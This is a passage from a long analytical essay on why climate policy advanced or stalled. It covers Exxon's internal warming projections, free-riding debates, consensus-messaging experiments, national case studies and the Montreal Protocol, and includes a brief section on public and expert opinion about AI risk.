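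Stokes's cases show that passing a law doesn't end the fight over it, especially if the companies it hurts are still in business and those it helps are still small. But four states are too few to show how often utilities win, and California and New York raised their targets over the same years.

### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

Companies could also fight climate policy by disputing the science. Exxon is the best-documented case because it ran its own climate research from the late 1970s. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003, and 12 came from models that the company's scientists had built or run.

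On average they projected 0.20°C of warming per decade. Independent scientists projected 0.19°C. Ten of the 16 matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error, and other ways of counting put the share of accurate projections between 63% and 83%. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score:

skill = 1 − (projection's typical error / typical error from assuming no warming)

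A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72%. James Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38% and 66%.

In public, however, Exxon's executives cast doubt on climate science. A 1988 internal memo advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough to predict how the effects of 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from those of 450. Exxon's scientists had projected in 1982 that the difference would be 1.3°C.

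An executive who said in 1990 that nobody had yet proved a human cause was saying roughly what the IPCC said at the time. The IPCC didn't report a discernible human influence until 1995, and Exxon's scientists had expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. Raymond had no such excuse in 2005, when he told a television interviewer that natural variability, such as sunspots, might explain the warming.

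ExxonMobil didn't keep all of its research secret. Five of the 12 documents that contained projections were peer-reviewed papers, so other scientists could read them. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, which is a reason to check their work, and readers can do so because the documents are in public archives. The documents are strong evidence that ExxonMobil misled people, but they can't show how many people believed the company or whether any law failed as a result.

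### Free riding abroad or conflict at home?

Olson's logic also applies to countries. Suppose cutting a tonne of CO2 prevents $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in the country that makes the cut. That country has a reason to make cuts that cost up to $10 a tonne, although the world would gain from any cut that costs less than $100. It does better still if other countries cut while it doesn't, which is called free riding. For decades most economists and many diplomats saw this as the central obstacle to climate policy, and they looked for a treaty that would punish free riders.

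Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged this view in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that if governments mainly feared free riders, each would act only when others did, and few would act without a treaty to enforce cooperation. They found neither pattern. For example, Europe went ahead with Kyoto after the United States rejected it, and no other country followed Trump out of the Paris Agreement. They concluded that climate policy depends mainly on whether the groups that would gain from it defeat the groups that would lose from it within each country.

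Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free riding don't predict either pattern, so the evidence can't count against those models. In the example above, the country gains $10 a tonne whatever others do, so it makes the cuts that cost less than $10 without a treaty and has no reason to change course when others do more or less. It is still free riding, because it doesn't make the cuts that cost between $10 and $100.

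In *Reply*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained that evidence for free riding has consistently been lacking. Kennard and Schnakenberg are right that free riding is logically compatible with many patterns of behaviour, but that means it doesn't do much to explain why one country acted and another didn't.

Some models predict that a country will do less when others do more, because its extra effort is then worth less. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found the opposite. When the average strictness of other countries' policies rose by one point on a standard index, a country's own policies became 0.8 to 1.0 points stricter the following year. Melnick thinks governments learn from each other that green policies can be beneficial. Cheaper solar panels could also have led many countries to adopt stricter policies at the same time, and he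 presents the result as a correlation, not proof of a cause.

Domestic politics better explains which governments acted and when, while free riding helps explain why even the willing ones did far less than the world needed. In the US Senate, domestic interests and concern about free riding reinforced each other. Senators objected in the 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution that China and India would escape limits, which was a complaint about free riding, and the resolution's lead sponsor represented a coal state. Coal companies could use the same argument without mentioning the science.

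### Was doubt the main obstacle?

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, makes the best-known case that doubt about climate science was deliberately manufactured. It follows a small group of scientists, several of them physicists who became prominent during the Cold War, through disputes about smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and the climate. One was Frederick Seitz, who had overseen research funding for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds before he accused Ben Santer of corrupting the IPCC's 1995 report. The group used much the same method each time. They only had to make the science look unsettled, since people who think experts disagree see little reason to act. Oreskes and Conway think fear of government regulation drove these men more than money did.

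Industry documents support part of this. In 1995, advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies among others, wrote in a draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied, but the coalition kept stressing uncertainty in public. In 1998, a plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science. According to Time, fossil fuel interests paid for campaigns after Kyoto that tied climate action to the liberal agenda.

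In his Asterisk essay, Alex Trembath agrees that climate denial is real but thinks Oreskes and Conway gave it far too much weight. He argues that treaties could phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer because industry used them in small amounts and could replace them fairly easily. But most of modern life still depended on coal and oil in 2024, when the world produced about 9 billion tons of coal and 35 billion barrels of oil. He also argues that most people accept the science and support climate policy in general, but won't pay much for it. On this view, diplomats would have failed even if no company had disputed the science.

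Trembath gives no figures for willingness to pay, but surveys support his claim. In a 2018 poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 57% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to fight climate change, and 23% would pay $40. In 2009 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that Waxman–Markey would cost the average household about $175 a year by 2020, or nearly $15 a month. That is cheap for a law of its size, but probably more than most voters wanted to pay.

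Washington State has voted on carbon pricing three times. In 2016 voters rejected a carbon tax by 59% to 41%, although the oil industry spent little against it and the revenue would have been returned to people, mainly through tax cuts. In 2018 they rejected a carbon fee by 57% to 43%, after oil companies spent about $30 million against it. The proposals differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the industry's spending made no obvious difference. In 2024, 62% voted to keep a cap-and-trade law that the legislature had passed in 2021, even though its opponents blamed it for higher petrol prices. Voters may be more willing to keep paying for an existing climate policy than to approve a new one.

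Trembath's account best fits the 1990s, when the Senate objected to Kyoto's terms without disputing the science. It fits later years less well. American power companies met the Clean Power Plan's 2030 target by 2019 without the plan, so fossil fuels were easier to replace than opponents had claimed, at least in that industry. Willingness to pay also depends partly on what people believe. Someone who thinks the warming is natural won't pay even $1 a month to stop it, so campaigns to spread doubt could have helped cause the reluctance that Trembath treats as a separate explanation.

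Doubt about climate science probably did more to keep Republicans opposed after 2000 than to cause the first refusals to act. Companies could also oppose climate policy without casting doubt on the science. BP publicly accepted the case for acting on climate change in 1997 and said it supported a price on carbon. In 2018 it gave about $13 million to defeat Washington's carbon fee, more than any other company, arguing that the measure was badly designed.

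## Does telling people that experts agree change anything?

If doubt about the science held back climate policy, removing that doubt should increase support for the policy. Frank Luntz assumed this in 2002, when he advised Republicans to keep stressing uncertainty. Psychologists have since tested the idea with consensus messaging, which means telling people what share of experts agree on a claim to change their beliefs. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, a figure researchers got by rating papers and surveying scientists. This was new to most Americans, only 12% of whom put the agreement at 90% or higher in a 2014 survey.

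### The gateway belief model

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues proposed that a message about expert agreement works in steps. It first raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate then strengthens the person's belief that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and makes the person worry more. These beliefs and this worry increase support for action. The estimate is the "gateway" because, in the model, the message affects everything else through it.

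The team tested this on 1,104 Americans, who answered the same questions before and after the experiment on scales from 0 to 100. Most saw some version of the 97% message, as text, a pie chart or a metaphor, and a control group did not. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. The paper also gives coefficients for each later link, meaning how far one answer moved for every point that another moved. Multiplying along the links gives the expected effect at each step:

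belief that the climate is changing = 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points

belief that humans are the cause = 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points

worry = (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.5 × 0.07) + (1.9 × 0.13) = 1.25 points

support for action = (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) = 0.5 points

A message that raises people's estimates of the scientific consensus by almost 13 points should increase support for action by about half a point on a 100-point scale.

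Dan Kahan, who had led the study of numeracy and climate opinion, reanalysed the 2015 study's data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). He found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or in their support for action, so the study hadn't shown that the message increases support. His result doesn't refute the model, because the experiment was too small to detect a difference of half a point.

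The later links also rest on weaker evidence than the first. The researchers could randomly assign who saw the message, but not who became more worried. People whose worry rose also tended to become more supportive, but something else, such as a wish to please the researchers, could have raised both.

### Larger experiments

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans, half of them in a control group, and disguised its purpose with questions about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. Estimates of the consensus rose by 16.8 points among people who saw the message and 0.6 points among those who didn't. Support for action, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.11 in the first group and 0.03 in the second.

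Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people online for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

Researchers compare such studies with a standard effect size:

d = (average in the message group − average in the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If d is 0.47, the average person in the message group gives a higher answer than about 68% of the control group. If d is 0.02, the figure is about 51%. A figure of 50% would mean the message had no effect.

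The published figures from the 2019 study look larger than the others partly because van der Linden and colleagues divided by the variation in how much people *changed*, which is smaller than the variation in their answers. The middle column below uses the variation in answers instead, so the two studies are easier to compare.

| Outcome | US 2019, as published | US 2019, recalculated | 27 countries, 2024 |
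|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The results after the first step are nearly the same. Estimates of the consensus probably changed less in the 27 countries because people there already estimated it at about 85% on average, compared with about 67% in the American sample.

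Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence that the message had no effect on support for action, though their margin of error is wide enough to include the small American effect. The question was also easy, because it asked whether society should do more or less about climate change without mentioning a tax or any other cost.

They also tested a stronger message, which added that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis, but it did not increase worry or support more than the 97% figure alone did. People may already have known roughly how many scientists think this, since their average guess was only four points too low. Or 88% may suggest that scientists substantially disagree, and earlier experiments had found that even a little visible dissent among experts makes a consensus message less persuasive.

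Kahan's theory that people protect the beliefs of their group predicts that conservatives will resist the message or even move away from it. In both studies, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, largely because they started lower (62% against 76% in the American study). But in the American study, this larger shift didn't reliably produce a larger change in what conservatives themselves believed about the climate. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that learning what scientists think is less threatening than revising one's own politics. This would explain why the message is so effective at raising people's estimates of the consensus, and perhaps also why the higher estimates have so little further effect.

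### Support for particular policies

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making the problem feel closer to people's own lives raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Support for nine policies, including higher carbon taxes on fossil fuels, rose the most, by 2.6 points, when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future.

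A message that 99% of expert climate scientists agree was also among the 11. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) analysed 51,224 of the participants by ideology. The consensus message did not significantly raise belief or policy support among liberals or conservatives. It did lead liberals to do more of a tedious number-checking task that paid for planting trees, which none of the other ten did. Average belief was already close to 86 out of 100 before any message, so it had little room to rise.

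Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. These figures are not good evidence that the two countries differ, because the study spread 411 Romanians over 12 groups, so only about 34 of them would have read the message.

Two recent studies are more favourable. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found a significant effect on support for action. Van der Linden, who developed the model, co-wrote the paper. Pooling studies makes a tiny effect easier to detect but doesn't make it bigger, and the evidence for the later links in the model is still correlational.

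*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between political parties. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, the most successful message combined the consensus with a warning about fake debates. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

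Consensus messaging therefore probably increases support for action slightly. Even a slight effect could be worth having, since repeating a sentence takes almost no effort. But Washington State's voters rejected a carbon fee by about 13 points in 2018, and no message in these experiments raised support by nearly enough to close a gap that size.

The last link may be weak because people judge a policy mostly on other grounds. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for a policy depended on whether people thought it would cut emissions and how they thought it would affect poor households and their own finances. Learning that 97% of scientists agree on the cause of warming gives people no information about any of these. Explaining how policies work and who benefits raised support, whereas information about the effects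 of climate change did not.

### Hadn't campaigners already tried this?

Kahan also objected that campaigners had been publicising the consensus for years and public opinion had hardly moved. The day after John Cook and colleagues published the 97% figure in May 2013, Barack Obama's Twitter account tweeted it to more than 30 million followers. In Gallup's polls since 2008, Democrats have become more convinced that humans are the main cause of warming and Republicans less convinced.

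Van der Linden and colleagues reply that most people never took in the message, as the 12% figure suggests, and that those who did also heard the opposite. There is good experimental support for the second point. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites studies in which people lowered their estimates of expert agreement after reading material from sceptic organisations, seeing news reports that gave sceptics too much space, or watching a conspiracy video.

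In a 2017 experiment, van der Linden and others showed people the 97% figure together with a petition in which thousands of supposed scientists rejected human-caused warming. The petition cancelled almost all of the figure's effect. When the researchers warned people in advance that political groups use such tactics, between a third and two-thirds of the effect remained.

This reply explains why the campaigns may have failed, but making it means conceding much of Kahan's point. People in an experiment read one sentence that nobody disputes, whereas in politics opponents respond and people see who is sending the message. A Republican who read Obama's tweet learned what scientists thought, and also that Obama wanted him to believe it. The tweet also said scientists agreed that climate change was "dangerous", which Cook's study hadn't measured.

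Researchers have begun to test the message that experts agree outside the laboratory. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) reports that beliefs shifted when research assistants read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, but the sample is very small. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies in which people's estimates of the consensus were still higher days or weeks after they heard the message. A climate law can take years to pass, so campaigners would have to keep repeating the message, but it seems to have less effect on people who have heard it before.

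### Do legislators respond to expert agreement?

A legislator's opinion matters more directly than a voter's, but the best experiments on politicians used topics other than climate. Nathan Lee (2022) showed American state and local policymakers what experts had found about three policy disputes. Their beliefs and preferences moved towards the evidence, even when it was unwelcome to their party. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. A year or two later, those mayors' towns were about ten percentage points more likely than others to be sending such letters.

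Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) got a less encouraging result from 954 Danish politicians, who tended to misread figures on public services when the figures contradicted their views on privatisation. Giving the politicians more evidence made this bias worse.

Reminder letters are cheap and no industry lobbies against them, so the Brazilian result is weak evidence about carbon taxes. The subject of the Danish study was closer to climate policy because politicians had already taken sides on it. In 2005, US senators recognised the scientific consensus on climate change and voted down a cap on emissions on the same day, which also suggests that legislators can accept a consensus without acting on it.

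### Experiments on AI

Few researchers, if any, have told people what share of AI experts hold some view about risk and compared their responses with a control group's. The nearest studies tested other influences on opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a March book talk at Harvard on existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. People who go to such a talk are already interested, and surveying them before and after it can't separate the effect of expert opinion from that of the speaker's arguments. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with more than 10,000 participants, but they tested the effect of news headlines about AI's dangers, not of reports on how many experts agree.

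In one large experiment, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Legislators engaged more with emails that contained expert information than with emails that simply described the think tank, but emails that told a story increased engagement by about as much. The experiment measured engagement, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

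The climate results may not carry over to AI, because the 97% message works by correcting people's underestimate of expert agreement. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American voters and AI experts in October 2023 to rate 18 large-scale risks from advanced AI. Both groups favoured regulation, but the voters thought the risks more likely and more harmful than the experts did, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the experts through an email circular, and opinions may have changed since 2023. But if the public still worries more than the experts, an accurate message about expert opinion could make some people less concerned about AI.

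## When did democracies act sooner, and was consensus the reason?

In the main cases, the timing of climate laws and repeals doesn't track the IPCC's growing certainty. Every government in the IPCC had the same reports. If scientific agreement had driven their decisions, democracies would have passed climate laws as the IPCC grew more certain, and repeals would have become rare.

| Policy | Adopted | IPCC's view of the human role at the time | What happened next |
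|---|---|---|---|
| German payments for renewable power | 1990 | Warming might be natural | Strengthened in 2000 |
| EU carbon market | 2003 | "Likely" the main cause | Tightened several times |
| UK Climate Change Act | 2008 | "Very likely" the main cause | Strengthened in 2019; Conservatives promised repeal in 2025 |
| Australian carbon price | 2011 | "Very likely" the main cause | Repealed in 2014, after the IPCC had moved to "extremely likely" |
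| Canadian consumer carbon charge | 2018 | "Extremely likely" the main cause | Ended in 2025, after the IPCC had moved to "unequivocal" |

### Britain's parties competed to go further

In 2005 two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a climate bill because they thought the UK government's plans were too weak. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) recounts that the Labour government resisted it. That December the Conservatives chose David Cameron as their leader. He wanted to repair the party's image after an election defeat, and in September 2006 he published his own climate bill. A former aide recalls the environment secretary, David Miliband, saying that Labour couldn't be the only major party against one. Labour agreed to a bill that November, and only five MPs voted against the act in October 2008.

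The IPCC's "very likely" finding came three months after Labour gave way, so it can't explain why the party changed its mind. The Stern Review, a government study of the economics of climate change, may have helped. It concluded in October 2006 that cutting emissions would cost about 1% of world GDP and unchecked warming at least 5%. But Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thinks Cameron's enthusiasm let Miliband win over a sceptical Treasury.

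Labour also had few miners left to defend. Britain employed fewer than 10,000 in 2008, down from well over 150,000 before the strike of 1984–85. The country still produced a lot of oil, but the act limits emissions inside Britain and does not restrict oil exports.

The act's design made it easy to support. It set a target of cutting emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, which was raised to net zero in 2019. It also requires governments to set five-year carbon budgets 12 years ahead, with advice from an independent committee. The act itself introduced no taxes or bans, so MPs could vote for it without imposing an immediate cost on anyone. Four countries had framework laws of this kind in 2008, and 69 had them by 2025.

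In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, though she said she still believed that climate change was real. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the act forces ministers into policies that raise energy bills and drive out industry while emissions rise elsewhere. Carbon Brief objects that the act leaves the choice of policies to ministers. That is correct, but they must choose policies that add up to the target, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that their plans were unlawful.

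Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who set the net-zero target, called repeal a "catastrophic mistake" and pointed out that the science hadn't changed, according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*. But the Conservatives faced different competition in 2025, when they were losing voters to Reform UK, than in 2006, when they were chasing voters in the centre. Reform, a party to their right, led the polls and also wanted to drop net zero. To repeal the act, the Conservatives would first have to win a general election, which Bob Ward of the London School of Economics notes is due by August 2029. A government with a majority could then repeal it quickly, because Britain has no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote rule.

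### Germany paid the winners, and the EU found a voting rule

In June 1990, when the IPCC still thought the warming might be natural, Helmut Kohl's conservative-led German government set a goal of cutting CO2 emissions by a quarter by 2005. Later that year parliament passed a law that made utilities buy power from small wind, solar and hydro plants at up to 90% of the average retail price. Its early champions were a Green and a Bavarian conservative who wanted to help the owners of small hydro plants. The big utilities were busy taking over East Germany's power system and barely resisted.

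A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens replaced this law in 2000 with fixed payments guaranteed for 20 years. Proportional representation had allowed the Greens to enter government with 6.7% of the vote in 1998. In Britain, the same share spread evenly across the country would probably have won them no seats.

The payments also made Olson's logic work in favour of climate policy. Farmers, cooperatives, homeowners and turbine makers each gained a lot and organised to keep the law, while all electricity customers shared the cost through a surcharge. The surcharge peaked in 2017 at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The government shielded much of heavy industry from it, which removed one powerful opponent. The Christian Democrats had voted against the law in 2000 but kept it when they returned to power in 2005. Renewables supplied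 6% of Germany's electricity in 2000 and now supply more than half.

Germany was much slower to close its existing coal plants. A union and regional politicians supported lignite, a dirty brown coal. In 2020, parliament set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power and promised the mining regions up to €40 billion.

The EU adopted a carbon market in large part because of its voting rules. The European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992, but EU taxes need unanimous support, and Britain was among the governments that refused. Emissions trading counts as environmental policy, which a qualified majority can pass. Governments agreed on it in 2003, and the market opened in 2005. It capped emissions from power stations and factories, and companies received nearly all their permits free.

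The industry accepted the policy because it got free permits, and for years the policy did little. The permit price fell almost to zero in 2007 and was below €10 a tonne for most of 2012–2017. Governments then withdrew surplus permits, and the price reached €100 in February 2023. By 2024 the sites covered by the market emitted about half as much as in 2005, though subsidies for renewables and weak industrial output account for part of the drop. A second market will cover petrol and heating fuel, whose prices voters notice more. In December 2025 EU negotiators postponed its start from 2027 to 2028.

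### Two carbon prices that voters could see

Australia is one of the world's largest coal exporters, and in 2011 it got about 70% of its electricity from coal. Even so, both main parties promised emissions trading at the 2007 election. Labor won and brought a bill to the Senate, and in late 2009 the opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to support it. His Liberal colleagues replaced him with Tony Abbott by 42 votes to 41. The Senate rejected the bill the next day, 41 to 33. Five Green senators voted against it because they thought it was too weak, and it would have passed with their support.

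Julia Gillard, Labor's next prime minister, said before the 2010 election that no government she led would introduce a carbon tax. She lost her majority, needed the Greens' support to stay in office, and passed a carbon price of A$23 a tonne that began in July 2012. Much of the revenue went back to households through tax cuts and benefits. Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax", won in 2013 and repealed it in July 2014.

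Doubt about the science had more influence here than in the other four cases. Abbott called the argument for human-caused warming "absolute crap" in 2009. But he fought the 2013 election on electricity bills and Gillard's broken promise, and he kept the country's emissions target. Labor, back in power since 2022, has avoided another carbon price that households pay directly. In 2023 it tightened emission limits on about 215 large industrial sites, using a scheme Abbott's government had created. The Liberals dropped their support for net zero by 2050 in November 2025.

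Canada's consumer charge began in 2019 at C$20 per tonne of CO2 and reached C$80 in 2024, about 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. Ottawa returned about 90% of the money to households, and most got back more than they paid in the charge. But surveys found that many people didn't know about the rebate or underestimated it. They saw the charge whenever they filled the tank. Prices of nearly everything also rose sharply after 2021. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, took up Abbott's slogan.

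Mark Carney, a Liberal who had been the UN's special envoy on climate finance, became prime minister in March 2025. He clearly accepted the IPCC's findings, but he set the consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April and won an election four weeks later. He kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, which the Canadian Climate Institute had estimated would deliver 20–48% of the country's expected emissions cuts by 2030, compared with 8–14% from the consumer charge. Canada therefore lost much less of its climate policy than the political fight suggested.

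Canada and Britain both elect MPs by first past the post, so the electoral system alone can't explain why Britain's law lasted and Canada's didn't. Coal and oil explain more, since Australia and Canada export far more of them than Germany and Britain do. Policy design also mattered. Opponents in Canada and Australia could point to a carbon price, whereas Britain's act didn't contain one and the EU's carbon price fell first on companies. The German surcharge was also visible, but it had hundreds of thousands of recipients to defend it.

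### Are democracies better at this in general?

Five cases are too few to show whether democracy itself helps. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries over 1990–2004 and measured commitments separately from results. Their commitment score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how early a country ratified the UNFCCC and the Kyoto Protocol, whether it filed its climate reports, and whether it paid its UNFCCC dues on time. They scored results by the level and growth of CO2 emissions per person, with higher scores for lower emissions or slower growth.

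With income, trade and other factors held constant, the effect of moving from the least democratic score (1, China) to the most democratic (7, Canada) is six times the coefficient for democracy:

commitment: 6 × 0.0312 = 0.19

emissions level: 6 × 0.0095 = 0.06

emissions growth: 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero

Democracies did worse on another index, which judges emissions against income. Bättig and Bernauer conclude that democracy clearly improves commitments but has an ambiguous effect on emissions. Norway, for example, scored 0.83 on commitment while its emissions per person grew by 1.8% a year from 1990. The United States scored 0.63, and its emissions per person barely changed. Britain and Germany did well on both, but in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), Reiner Grundmann attributes their early cuts largely to luck, since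 Britain shut its mines and East German industry collapsed.

The study offers a partial explanation for the gap between words and deeds. Democracies had particular trouble with transport emissions, perhaps because voters resist limits on driving, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. The study also found that countries facing larger changes in their climate did not make stronger commitments. At least up to 2004, information about the danger hadn't produced enough demand for action to show up in the data.

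A country could earn much of its commitment score by quickly ratifying a treaty that required very little and then doing the paperwork. The data also end before most of the laws in the table above took effect, so the study can't show whether democracies later fulfilled their promises.

Later research asked why democracies differ so much from one another. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (Povitkina, 2018) found that democracies emit less than other states only where corruption is low. This helps in comparing countries worldwide, but it explains little of the difference between Britain and Australia, since neither is very corrupt. *Effects of political institutions on air quality* (Bernauer and Koubi, 2009) found cleaner air in democracies with strong green parties and dirtier air in those with strong unions, which fits both Germany's experience and Mildenberger's account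 of unions in carbon-intensive industries. It also found cleaner air under presidential systems than parliamentary ones, which is evidence against blaming America's slowness on its presidential system. But it measured sulphur dioxide, a local pollutant that voters can smell, and its findings may not hold for CO2, which few voters notice.

### What scientists knew when governments signed the Montreal Protocol

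The standard example of governments acting on science is the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which they agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed in 1974 that CFCs were too stable to break down in the lower air, so they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. Chlorine (Cl) destroys ozone (O3), the gas that shields the ground from that light:

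Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

By 1987 nearly all specialists accepted this chemistry and expected that steady growth in CFC use would eventually thin the ozone layer. About 150 scientists had said so in a 1985 international assessment. Specialists disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose. Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted a loss of 16%, but by 1983 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

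No one had shown that the ozone loss had begun, either. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that thirty years of measurements had found no significant thinning outside Antarctica. The models predicted none for at least another twenty years at the emission rates of the time, and the few readings of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, but the models hadn't predicted it, and many researchers thought it might have a natural cause.

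Within weeks of the signing, an expedition reported high chlorine levels in the Antarctic stratosphere and the deepest ozone hole yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review of the measurements, found that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Benedick says that this put the role of CFCs beyond dispute. Grundmann (2018) disagrees in *Ozone and climate governance*, saying that the panel agreed on the decline but not on the cause. Each is partly right, because the panel blamed chlorine firmly for the Antarctic hole and more tentatively for the losses elsewhere.

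Ozone science in 1987 was about as far along as climate science was in 1990. In both cases researchers understood the mechanism and expected harm, but hadn't yet detected it with confidence. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but their 1992 climate treaty set no binding limits on greenhouse gases.

### Did the scientists persuade governments?

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), based on more than 35 interviews, Peter Haas gives most of the credit for CFC regulation to an epistemic community. Its members were atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries who shared values and standards for judging evidence, and who wanted CFCs regulated. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped draft policy. They did this by persuading individuals and by holding posts through which decisions passed. Haas argues that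 their most important achievement was winning over the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, which changed the choices facing every other government and company.

European governments had the same science as the Americans but opposed strong controls. According to Benedick, company executives sat on European delegations, and the Americans once found an official negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) repeats the simpler explanation that policymakers "listened to science", which doesn't account for Europe's opposition.

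Business interests explain this split better. American consumers turned against CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the US government then banned most of them. American producers lost about a fifth of the world market as a result, while European companies kept selling. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how overcapacity then held down US CFC prices for a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and DuPont expected to be better than its rivals at making them. Refrigerator makers could afford the increase because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes and apply to European companies too.

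There were also few companies to persuade. Five firms in four countries dominated production, and DuPont had about a quarter of world capacity. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont had identified the leading substitute for use in refrigeration in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

Substitutes alone wouldn't have ended CFC use, though. DuPont stopped funding its research on them in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for a replacement they didn't need. Predicted ozone loss had shrunk by then, and regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 two of the company's scientists reran the models with realistic growth in CFC use and found serious ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont publicly supported international limits that September. By then the Antarctic hole had frightened the public. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".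 Managers also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty.

This restores part of Haas's case. DuPont's interest in a treaty depended on its managers believing that regulation was coming, and scientists contributed a lot to that belief. Scientists also shaped how the United States saw its national interest. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, the benefits would have been many times the costs, so free riding, a serious obstacle for CO2, was hardly a problem. But nobody could have made the EPA's estimate without the ozone models.

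Grundmann doubts that an epistemic community existed before the joint assessments of the mid-1980s. He sees a few outspoken scientists, along with campaigners and the press. One of those scientists was Rowland, whom many colleagues considered an extremist. American environmentalists were so active in London that the British government asked Washington to restrain them. Grundmann's and Haas's accounts differ less than they seem to, because both explanations depend on scientists who pushed for a particular policy.

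### A treaty built to be tightened

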